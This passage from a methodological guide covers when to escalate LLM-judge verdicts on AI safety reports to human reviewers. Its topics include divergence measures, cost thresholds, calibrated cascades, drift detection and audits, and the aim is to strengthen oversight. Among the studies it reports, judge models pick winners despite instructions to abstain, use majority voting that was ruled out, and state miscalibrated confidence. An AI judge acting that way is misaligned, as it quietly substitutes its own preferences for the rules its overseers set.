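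4. On reports with expert labels, the team counts how many changes corrected a verdict and how many spoiled one.

If the reviewers agree only after the second has read the first review, the team should record that they initially disagreed and that the second reviewer changed verdict after reading it. In the 1,000-report example, this would apply to 26 reports, and the second reviewer would have switched to the wrong verdict on 10 of them.

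The second stage adds cost, and the model may favour its own blind verdict when it sees both. One way around this is to give both reviews to a fresh copy of the model without saying who wrote them, since naming the author can also change scores. The closest test of the two-stage design used human examiners, who marked blind before comparing marks in Ofqual's best method, so a team should check on its own labelled reports that the second stage improves the final verdicts.

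## Choosing which divergences go to a human

Once both reviewers have given a verdict, a team must decide which reports a person should read. The simplest rule is to send every disagreement, but this includes trivial disagreements and misses cases where both reviewers agree on a wrong verdict. A more careful team would measure how far apart the verdicts are, estimate how often the first verdict is wrong in such cases, and weigh the harm from that error against the effort of a human review.

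### Measuring divergence

*Divergence* is the distance between the two reviewers' verdicts on one case. With plain labels, divergence is 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they differ. With a rubric, it can be the number of criteria on which the reviewers differ, with extra weight for any criterion that can fail a report by itself. If the second reviewer returns no usable verdict, the team should treat the case as a disagreement, because the first verdict is still unconfirmed.

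Scores need an adjustment first, because one reviewer may be stricter than the other on everything. Using a sample of reports that both reviewers scored, the team rescales the second reviewer's scores to the first's average and spread:

adjusted score = (second's score − second's average) × (first's standard deviation / second's standard deviation) + first's average

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes rescaling to the same mean and standard deviation as a popular way to match automated essay scores to human ones. Suppose the first reviewer averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the second averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. After rescaling, a 3 from the second reviewer becomes 3.5. The divergence is then 0.5 if the first reviewer gave a 4 and 1.5 if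 it gave a 2, although the raw gap is one point in both cases. Strictness can vary with the kind of work, as it did between languages in the translation study by Burkert and colleagues, so the averages should come from similar reports.

Some reviewers give a probability for each label, for example the share of repeated runs that return it. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two such sets of probabilities, p and q:

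JS = H((p + q) / 2) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. JS is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses the simpler Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets' probabilities and runs from 0 to 2.

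| First reviewer's probability of a pass | Second reviewer's | Most likely labels | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Differ | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | Match | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | Match | 0 | 0 |

The first pair's probabilities hardly differ and the second pair's differ much more, even though only the first pair disagree on the label. In the last row the divergence is zero even though both reviewers are close to guessing, so a low divergence does not mean the verdict is safe. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the best escalation rule amounts to a threshold on the divergence between a model's probabilities and the true ones. A team doesn't know the true probabilities, and a second reviewer's are an imperfect substitute.

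The team therefore has to use labelled reports to learn how likely the first verdict is to be wrong for a given divergence. It can group those reports by the size and direction of the divergence and count how often the first verdict was wrong in each group.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

The rule for using those error rates comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), worked out when a program should decline to classify a case. Let p be the probability that the standing verdict is wrong, C the cost of that error and R the cost of a review. Leaving the verdict alone costs p × C on average. A review costs R, if the human always reaches the right answer. The team should therefore escalate when

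p × C > R, or equivalently p > R / C

It only has to determine whether p is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so it doesn't need p's exact value.

In the 1,000-report example, suppose the first reviewer's verdict stands unless a human changes it. A review costs 1 unit, flagging a sound report costs 2, and passing a bad one costs 30 or, in a more dangerous setting, 100. The last two columns give p × C for each group.

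| Reviewers' verdicts | Reports | First verdict wrong | Chance wrong | Cost per report if a miss costs 30 | Cost per report if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both pass | 826 | 22 | 2.7% | 0.80 | 2.66 |
| Both flag | 66 | 24 | 36.4% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Only the second flags | 54 | 18 | 33.3% | 10.00 | 33.33 |
| Only the first flags | 54 | 36 | 66.7% | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If a miss costs 30 units, only the two groups of disagreements have an expected error cost per item above the review cost of 1. Sending nothing to a human would cost 1,320 units in errors, and sending everything would cost 1,000 in reviews. Sending only the 108 disagreements would cost 816, with 108 for the reviews and 708 for the errors that both reviewers share.

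If a miss counts as 100 units, the agreed passes are worth reviewing too, and only the 66 agreed flags can be accepted without review. The total is then 982 units, compared with 1,000 for having a person read everything. The two models save almost no human work in this case, because their agreement on a pass is not reliable enough.

Ranking reports only by their chance of error would put them in the wrong order. Flags that both reviewers agree on are wrong slightly more often than passes that the second reviewer disputes, but leaving a disputed pass alone does nearly 14 times as much harm as leaving an agreed flag alone.

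The agreed passes are worth reviewing if a miss costs more than 826/22, or about 37.5 units. This break-even cost is uncertain because it is based on only 22 errors. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.8% to 4.0%, so the break-even cost could be between 25 and 57 units. A team that puts the cost of a miss at 30 units can't be sure that it should leave the agreed passes unreviewed.

Agreed passes don't all need the same treatment. Suppose the 200 with the least confident verdicts contain 12 of the 22 bad reports. Their error rate is 6%, so leaving one unread has an expected loss of 1.8 units, and a person should read them. The other 626 have an error rate of 1.6% and an expected loss of 0.48 units each, so they can stand.

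Such finer estimates help only if the probabilities are accurate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. It set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for an expert review at 1. With these penalties, an expert should check a "safe" prediction if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "warm" prediction only if that chance is above 33%.

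The researchers compared two estimates of that chance, one from the program's own confidence and one from a model that combined six kinds of signal. The combined model was slightly better at ranking errors above correct predictions, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it cost more, at 0.567 units per day compared with 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. It had to estimate risks of around 1% from only 1,195 days of data, which is difficult. The combined model beat the confidence rule on six of 12 other prediction programs. A team with a few hundred labelled reports has little reason to expect better results from a complicated risk score.

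### Escalation rules in use

In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent corrections to humans only when two language models disagreed about them. A version of GPT-4o had corrected essays by learners of English, and 1,730 of its corrections differed from the reference answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each decided whether GPT-4o's correction was better, the reference was better or both were equally valid. They agreed on 64.34% of the corrections, and those verdicts were final. Two people judged the rest, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.975.

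The published percentages imply that the people called about 69% of the disputed corrections equally valid. So in most of the disagreements, either correction would have been acceptable, and the judges differed mainly on when to declare a tie. If a wrong tie does little harm, many of these cases would not go to a human under Chow's rule.

Labib and colleagues report that the method reduced human effort by 64%, a figure that is accurate only if disputed cases take no longer than the others. They also report 82% agreement between the models and human experts, but don't say which corrections this covers. If it applies to the 1,113 agreed verdicts, about 200 of them would have differed from a human's, and the rule sent none of those to a person.

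Examiners have used similar rules for longer. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, used a program called e-rater to check human essay scores. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, describe the procedure:

1. One person and e-rater each score the essay.
2. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands.
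3. If they are not, a second person scores the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores.
4. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person scores it.

*Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) gives the permitted gap as 0.5 points. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) still mentions an e-rater score but gives no gap, so the rule may have changed.

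Under this procedure a faulty program can waste readers' time, but its score can't enter the final result. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased e-rater. The need for extra human scoring rose by 5% to 8%, while the final scores came closer to those from all-human scoring, probably because more essays had a second human reader. The extra readings may not be spread evenly across groups of test takers. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable differences between e-rater's and people's average scores for some demographic groups, and a fixed gap will tend to send more of those groups' essays to a second reader.

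Texas uses a program as the first reviewer of its school exams. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the program scored about 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, and people rescored 28% of them. They had three reasons to do so:

| Reason for human scoring | Share of all answers |
|---|---:|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 2.3% |
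| Low confidence | 16.4% |

The low-confidence rule was meant to select the tenth of answers on which the program was least likely to match a human. It selected more than a tenth because Texas retrained the program during the exam period and applied the rule to both versions. When a human scored an answer, that score always replaced the program's.

The random check, which a disagreement-only rule lacks, shows how often the program is wrong when nothing looks suspicious. A team needs the same information about agreed passes to apply the cost rule. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has also automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. Errors are no more likely there, but they matter more, so this rule is based on C instead of p.

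Testing bodies also check a program as a whole before they rely on it. Casabianca and colleagues list three widely used criteria, which date from 2012:

- Quadratically weighted kappa between program and human is at least 0.70.
- That kappa is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The average scores differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

Texas also requires that exact agreement be no more than 5.25 percentage points lower than between two humans. Each reviewer in the 1,000-report example has a kappa of 0.49 with the experts, so neither would meet the first criterion. However, 0.70, like any fixed cut-off for kappa, is harder to reach when one label is rare.

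### Doubts about the facts and disputes about the standard

Two reviewers may disagree because one overlooked a paragraph, which a person can settle by reading the report. They may also disagree because the rubric doesn't specify whether a minor omission should fail an otherwise thorough report. Another reader would only add an opinion, so whoever is responsible for the standard has to decide.

Lail separates these two kinds of doubt statistically. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would split on a case. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the judge's uncertainty about that split, which more expert labels reduce. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is disagreement among the experts, which more labels don't reduce.

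Lail's model counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds the real labels to them. Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of experts would pass a report, and its prediction counts as five labels, so the tally starts at four passes and one fail. If three experts then fail the report, the tally is four of each, and the estimate falls to 50%. Another report might also be at 50%, but with 25 passes and 25 fails. Both have the same entropy, so a rule based on entropy would treat them alike. But the standard deviation of the estimate is about 17 percentage points for the first report and 7 for the second, so the team would learn much more from another expert's label on the first.

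Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. GPT-5.6-terra predicted how the people would split, and Lail compared rules for choosing a tenth of the pairs for further human labels. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty reduced the error, measured by Manhattan distance, by 15.0, compared with 8.2 for choosing by entropy. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, almost as much as epistemic uncertainty did.

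That limits what a safety team can learn from the result. New reports have no labels when the team decides which to escalate, so the number of labels can't help it choose between them. The model would have to recognise which reports the judge is bad at, but the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all of these sentence pairs.

The judge's stated confidence was not a good guide to which divergences should go to a human. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6-terra predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average error fell from 0.53 with no information about the bias to 0.007 with a detailed description, but its stated confidence also fell, from 91 out of 100 to 15.

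The Texas results contain both kinds of doubt. On low-confidence short answers, two people gave the same score about 6 percentage points less often than on randomly chosen ones, while agreement between the program and a person fell by 15 points. Much of the difficulty was specific to the program, so human scoring should help. On low-confidence essays, agreement between people fell by 12 points, and agreement with the program's two models fell by 14 and 19. These essays were hard for people too, so a single human score resolves less of the doubt.

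Disputes about the standard can also hide behind agreement. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study rubrics that list criteria without saying how to weigh them. Suppose one review of a safety report is sounder and another is more complete, and the rubric allows soundness any weight w between 0.3 and 0.7. With one point for the better review on each criterion, the sounder review leads by

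w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

which ranges from −0.4 to +0.4. The rubric therefore supports either choice, and a judge that picks a winner has added a preference of its own.

The researchers gave six open models the exact result on each of five criteria and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria favoured different answers. All six models judged every clear case correctly. On 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Across the models, 577 of these choices stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, and all 577 favoured the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out majority voting.

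Models that reasoned first almost never broke the rule when given the exact results. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers under a rubric with no weights, it picked a winner without stating its trade-off in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Two reviewers that both count criteria would agree on many such cases, so a team that looks only at disagreements would not notice the gap in its rubric.

A team can check for this before comparing verdicts. If the reviewers score each criterion separately, a program can calculate whether every permitted weighting gives the same result. If the weightings give different results, the case should go to the person who maintains the rubric. Human reviewers should record whether they settled a disagreement by finding a fact or by choosing between two readings of the rubric. If the same choice keeps coming up, changing the rubric once will prevent many later reviews.

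### Limits of the human reviewer

Human reviewers often don't have time for every case the cost rule selects. The team should then rank cases by the expected saving, p × C − R, and work down the list. If a miss costs 30 units, reviewing a report that only the second reviewer flags saves 9 units on average, while reviewing one that only the first flags saves 0.33. If the team has time for only 54 reviews, it should spend them all on reports that only the second reviewer flags, which would save 486 units in total. Another 54 reviews, of reports that only the first flags, would save just 18 more.

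The saving also depends on whether a person can correct the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should reflect this as well as the chance, impact and cost. In its test, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure when a fifth of cases could go to review. It did worse on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

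People make mistakes too. Yu and colleagues add the cost of these to the cost of a review:

cost of review = R + (1 − a) × [q × cost of a miss + (1 − q) × cost of a false flag]

Here a is the human's accuracy and q is the chance that the report is bad. In each group of disagreements, 18 of the 54 reports are bad, so q is one third. If the human is right 90% of the time and a miss counts as 30 units, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 1.33), or 2.13 units. That is still far below the 10 units from leaving a disputed pass alone, but it is more than the 1.33 units from leaving a flag that only the first reviewer raised, so those flags should now stand. Reviewing them reduces the expected loss only if the human is right more than about 97% of the time.

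Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a human review is worthwhile. On the 826 agreed passes, a 90% accurate human would make about 83 mistakes, compared with the models' 22. But the models' mistakes were all missed bad reports, while about 80 of the human's would be false flags and only two would be misses. If each miss counts as 100 units, the human's errors and time would add up to about 1,207 units, compared with 2,200 for leaving the passes alone. Real reviewers are unlikely to make both kinds of mistake at the same rate, so a team should measure each rate separately.

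The result of a review also depends on who does it, because people who follow the same rule can see different strengths in the same text. Pan and colleagues took people's scores for chatbot answers on several criteria and picked a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This winner contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average of other people's scores.

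A single human score can't always show that the first verdict was wrong. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Texas schools had requested human rescoring of about 21,600 reading tests, and that 28% of the scores changed. Schools choose which tests to send, and the state education agency lets scores rise but never fall. So even if the second scorer differed from the first only at random, every published change would be an increase. A judge who heard a lawsuit over the system noted that rescoring shows whether the scoring program and a human agreed, but not which of them was right.

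Human reviewers may also defer to what the models have written. The clearest evidence is Vidal Rodeiro's study, in which examiners stayed much closer to the original marks when they could see them. Those marks came from people, and examiners might defer more or less to a model, but hiding the model's verdict is an easy precaution. In Texas, human scorers do not see the program's score.

The two-stage design also works for human reviewers, who record a verdict on the safety report before opening the two reviews. If they receive only disputed reports, they know that one of the models flagged each of them. Mixing in some randomly chosen agreed reports weakens that hint and also provides the random check. Adding a few reports with known faults shows whether reviewers are still reading carefully. David DeMatthews, an education policy professor, raised the concern that "people stop checking" when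 discussing the Texas system in The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

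## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An escalation rule that looks safe on labelled reports can do worse on new ones. Suppose a team wants at most 10% of the verdicts it accepts without human review to be wrong, and it finds a rule with a 9% error rate on its labelled sample. The true rate could easily be 11%, because the sample is small and the team chose the rule that did best on it. *Selective evaluation* accounts for both problems. It accepts a verdict only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and it uses a statistical test to set that threshold with a margin for chance.

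Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out such a test for model judges. The user chooses two numbers. One is α, the largest acceptable share of accepted verdicts that differ from the human majority. The other is δ, the acceptable risk that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks this limit. With both at 10%, the accepted verdicts match humans at least 90% of the time, with 90% assurance. The procedure has five steps:

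1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human labels, drawn from the same source as the cases to come.
2. Have the judge give each case a verdict and a confidence score.
3. List the possible thresholds from strictest to loosest.
4. At each threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k. The threshold passes if k or fewer errors would have a probability below δ when the true error rate is α.
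5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution:

P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

Suppose a threshold accepts 100 calibration cases. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of five or fewer errors would be 0.058. This is below 0.10, so a threshold with five errors passes. The probability of six or fewer would be 0.117, so a threshold with six errors fails, although its observed error rate of 6% is well under the 10% limit. Equivalently, the upper bound on the true error rate is 9.1% after five errors and 10.3% after six.

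Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so statisticians compensate by making each test harder to pass. The fixed order makes this unnecessary because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has probability at most δ. The order works best when errors become more common as the threshold loosens, because otherwise one strict threshold that fails by bad luck ends the search too early.

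The strictest threshold also has to accept enough cases to pass. Even with no errors, passing at δ = 10% takes 22 accepted cases for an error limit of 10%, 45 for 5%, and 230 for 1%. A team that wants a very low error rate therefore needs hundreds of labels before it can accept anything.

### Divergence as the score

The test works with any score that tends to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so a team can use the divergence between its two reviewers, with a small divergence counting as high confidence. Suppose experts have labelled 400 reports, both reviewers have scored them, and the first reviewer's verdict stands whenever the team accepts a case. These invented counts show the test with α and δ both at 10%:

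| Largest divergence accepted | Reports accepted | First verdict wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 0.024 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 200 | 12 | 0.032 | Pass |
| 1.0 | 300 | 22 | 0.070 | Pass |
| 1.5 | 360 | 33 | 0.34 | Fail |

The team would accept reports with a divergence of up to 1.0 and send the remaining quarter to a human. The next threshold fails even though its observed error rate is 9.2%, because 33 errors in 360 are quite likely when the true rate is 10%.

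Plain pass or fail labels allow only two thresholds. In the 1,000-report example, accepting only agreed verdicts gives 46 errors in 892, with an upper bound of 6.2% on the error rate, so this threshold passes the test. Accepting every verdict gives the first reviewer's 100 errors in 1,000, which fails. The test therefore selects the simple rule of escalating every disagreement, and it also puts an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted verdicts.

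### A cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues used the judge's own confidence as their score. The confidence a model stated and the probability it gave to its verdict both overestimated how often humans would agree. They got better estimates by prompting the judge five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.22 to 0.10.

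They then arranged three judges in a *cascade*. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then, by the same rule, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the case got no automatic verdict. Each judge had its own threshold, calibrated only on the cases that the earlier judges had escalated. The overall error rate is an average of the three judges' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. To keep the total risk at δ, each judge gets a third of it. With δ = 10%, each test needs a probability below 0.033, so a threshold that accepts 100 cases can have at most four errors instead of five.

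The main experiment compared pairs of summaries. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs for calibration, set a target of 90% agreement with humans, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

| Method | Cases accepted | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepted when its own confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
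| GPT-4-turbo, loosest threshold with under 10% errors in the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method uses human labels but leaves no margin for chance, so it misses the target about half the time. The cascade accepted nearly as many cases and reached the target about as often as the test guarantees.

The cascade did not always save money, even though cheaper judges gave more than half of its verdicts, because each judge answered five times per case. On chatbot comparisons, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one answer per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as the same GPT-4-turbo baseline, and the share of cases it accepted fell only from 63% to 61%.

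All three judges are now old, so these coverage figures are a poor guide to current models. The test itself doesn't depend on which model gives the verdicts.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a looser guarantee that accepts more cases. Their rule works like a budget. Each accepted calibration case subtracts α if the verdict is right and adds 1 − α if it is wrong, and the total must be −1 or lower. For k errors among n accepted cases, this means

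k ≤ αn − 1

With a 10% limit and 100 accepted cases, SCOPE allows up to nine errors, while the binomial test used by Jung and colleagues allows up to five. The binomial test is stricter because it gives 90% assurance that the threshold a team actually gets from its calibration set meets the limit. SCOPE limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so the error rate at any one threshold may exceed the limit.

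To limit position effects, the uncertainty score averages the judge's probability for answer A across the two orders in which the answers can be shown. A judge that gives A 95% in one order and 35% in the other has an average of 65%, which counts as unsure.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration. Without selection, the judges were wrong 12% to 27% of the time. With a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Averages that close to the limit suggest that many single runs exceeded it. Coverage, the share of comparisons a judge could settle, ranged from 25% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% reduced Llama 3.1 70B's coverage on MT-Bench from 54% to 7%.

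These models date from 2024, so SCOPE updates the method more than the judges. The binomial test is still the better choice for a team with one calibration set and serious consequences for errors, because the team will use only one threshold and cannot average over others.

### How many labels to collect

More labels mainly reduce unnecessary escalation. Suppose a threshold has a true error rate of 5% and the limit is 10%. If it accepts 100 calibration cases, it passes with five errors or fewer, which happens 62% of the time. If it accepts 200, it passes with 14 or fewer, which happens about 92% of the time. With the smaller sample, the team would reject an acceptable threshold more than a third of the time and send humans cases they didn't need to review.

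Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured this with current models. They used Jev, the decision model that returns only probabilities, as the first judge and escalated its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. The fallback was a model instead of a human, and the researchers measured losses against GPT-6's accuracy. For each labelled case, d is +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. Their cautious rule picks the loosest threshold for which

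average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

so the cascade should lose no more than two percentage points, with 95% assurance. A simpler rule requires only that the observed average be at least −0.02. In a simulation, the researchers drew labelled pairs at random 2,000 times from RewardBench and JudgeBench, chose a threshold and tested it on the remaining pairs.

| Rule | Labels | Draws that lost more than two points | Median share escalated |
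|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple, one threshold | 96 | 44.0% | 6% |
| Simple, one threshold | 384 | 50.0% | 5% |
| Cautious, one threshold | 96 | 5.2% | 32% |
| Cautious, one threshold | 384 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Cautious, one per benchmark | 96 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Cautious, one per benchmark | 384 | 0.1% | 17% |

Raising the number of labels from 96 to 384 cut escalation under the cautious rule from 32% to 13%. More labels did not help the simple rule, which uses up the whole tolerance however precisely the error rate is estimated. Dividing 96 labels between two kinds of work, with a threshold for each, reduced both the risk and the escalation compared with a single threshold. A team that reviews two quite different kinds of report should therefore calibrate them separately before it collects more labels.

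Li and colleagues also ran the procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets, with 100 labelled pairs for each. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs, while the cascade and GPT-6 alone were both right on 90.2%. Because Jev was a weak first judge, the cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

With so few labels, the rule is less cautious than it looks. On both sets, the chosen threshold lost no pairs to GPT-6 in the labelled sample, so the standard deviation was zero and the formula gave a bound of zero loss. By the binomial calculation, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3% after no losses in 100 pairs, which is above the tolerance. Jung and colleagues' exact test avoids this mistake and is better suited to the rare errors of safety work.

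Escalating to a stronger model also does not correct errors that both models make. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench and repeated the other 15. If the final escalation is to a human, the team should calibrate the threshold against human labels rather than the stronger model's accuracy.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average error rate over all accepted cases that come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It gives no assurance about any particular case or group of cases.

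In the 1,000-report example, the rule that accepts every agreed verdict meets a 10% error limit, although 36% of the agreed flags are wrong. Testing each group that matters separately, with δ divided between the tests, fixes this. With 95% assurance for each group, the upper bound on the error rate for agreed passes is about 3.8%, so they would meet a 4% limit. The agreed flags would fail any reasonable limit, and a human should read them all.

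Using a single threshold hid a similar failure in the study by Li and colleagues. They chose the threshold from 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback. On new pairs, the cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench.

The confidence score can also be unreliable for some kinds of text. When Jev's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate. If pairs of the second kind are rare in the calibration set, their errors barely affect the average error rate. On general chatbot responses with no reference text to check against, Jev's average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5% of the time, and its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones.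 No threshold helps with such responses, and a sound test would accept almost none of Jev's verdicts on them.

Divergence has the same weakness when two reviewers confidently make the same errors. The calibration set includes these errors, so the guarantee accounts for them, but a stricter threshold cannot remove them. If these errors alone exceed the permitted error rate, the team needs a different second reviewer.

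### Changed reports and changed judges

A threshold can stop being valid when the share of bad reports changes. Suppose that share doubles from 10% to 20% in the example, and both reviewers judge bad and sound reports as before. The share of bad reports among agreed passes then rises from 2.7% to 5.8%, above the 4% limit.

Jung and colleagues found that a mild change in the data did little harm. They calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still reached each of five targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. The change was mild because the answers came from the same website and the same kind of users. The result doesn't show that a threshold would hold if a team's reports started to cover a new type of system.

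The judge can change too, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If disagreements rise, the team must find out whether the reports or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with human labels. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and a program tracks the gap between its score and the human one. New reports cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap changes, the judge has changed.

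The program treats each anchor as a bet that the gap has moved. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ × (original gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier anchors only. The gaps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.1 in the judge's score changes the gap by 0.05. If the judge has not changed, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%. If every anchor came out 0.1 lower than before and λ were 2, the wealth would grow by a factor of 1.1 each time and reach 100 after 49 anchors.

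This arrangement lets a team check after every anchor without raising the risk of false alarms. Li simulated runs in which nothing had changed. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of them, compared with 3% for the betting method.

Li tested two real changes to the judge, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one after every five items. The first was an update from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made scores slightly more lenient. The method detected it in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, but in only 7% of runs with 50 anchors and re-scoring after every 20 items. The second change was a stricter prompt, which lowered scores and made the product under test look worse. The method attributed the drop to the judge if the anchors gave an alarm no later than 300 items after the product's own alarm.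 This attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the product had also got worse. The method reports only the judge when both have changed, so the team must check the product again after dealing with the judge.

Detection was slow, taking a median of about 500 items for the version update, so a team that handles 1,000 reports could make half its decisions with an invalid threshold before the alarm. The team should use a fixed version of each model where the developer offers one, and retest as soon as a version changes.

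If only the judge changed, the old human labels are still valid, so the team can have the new version score the calibration set and then repeat the threshold test. If the reports changed, the team needs new human labels.

### Auditing agreed cases

Random checks of agreed cases, like those in Texas, can show whether the error limit still holds, but small audits easily miss rare errors. In the 1,000-report example, auditing 100 of the 826 agreed passes would find 2.7 of the 22 bad reports on average, but would find none about 6% of the time.

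| Agreed passes audited | Average number of bad reports found | Chance of finding none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 200 | 5.3 | 0.2% |

An audit of 100 reports that finds no bad ones is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. At 95% confidence, it rules out 23 or more bad reports among the 826, but there could still be as many as 22. If the audit finds three, the best estimate for the whole group is 3 × 826 / 100, or about 25, but the true number could be from roughly 5 to 70.

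The random audits also provide fresh labels for the threshold test, because they are drawn from the cases that the rule accepts. Results from successive weeks can be combined as long as neither the reports nor the reviewers have changed.

### How few human labels a judge allows

All these methods need human labels. A team can try to reduce the number by combining a few human labels with many verdicts from the second reviewer, using the labels to correct the second reviewer's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

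The reason lies in how closely the judge's marks follow the true ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the two, with each case marked 1 if the evaluated model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the judge has marked a very large number of cases, the best correction gives

labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

A saving of more than half would require ρ² above 0.5, and a judge that makes at least as many errors as the model it evaluates cannot reach that.

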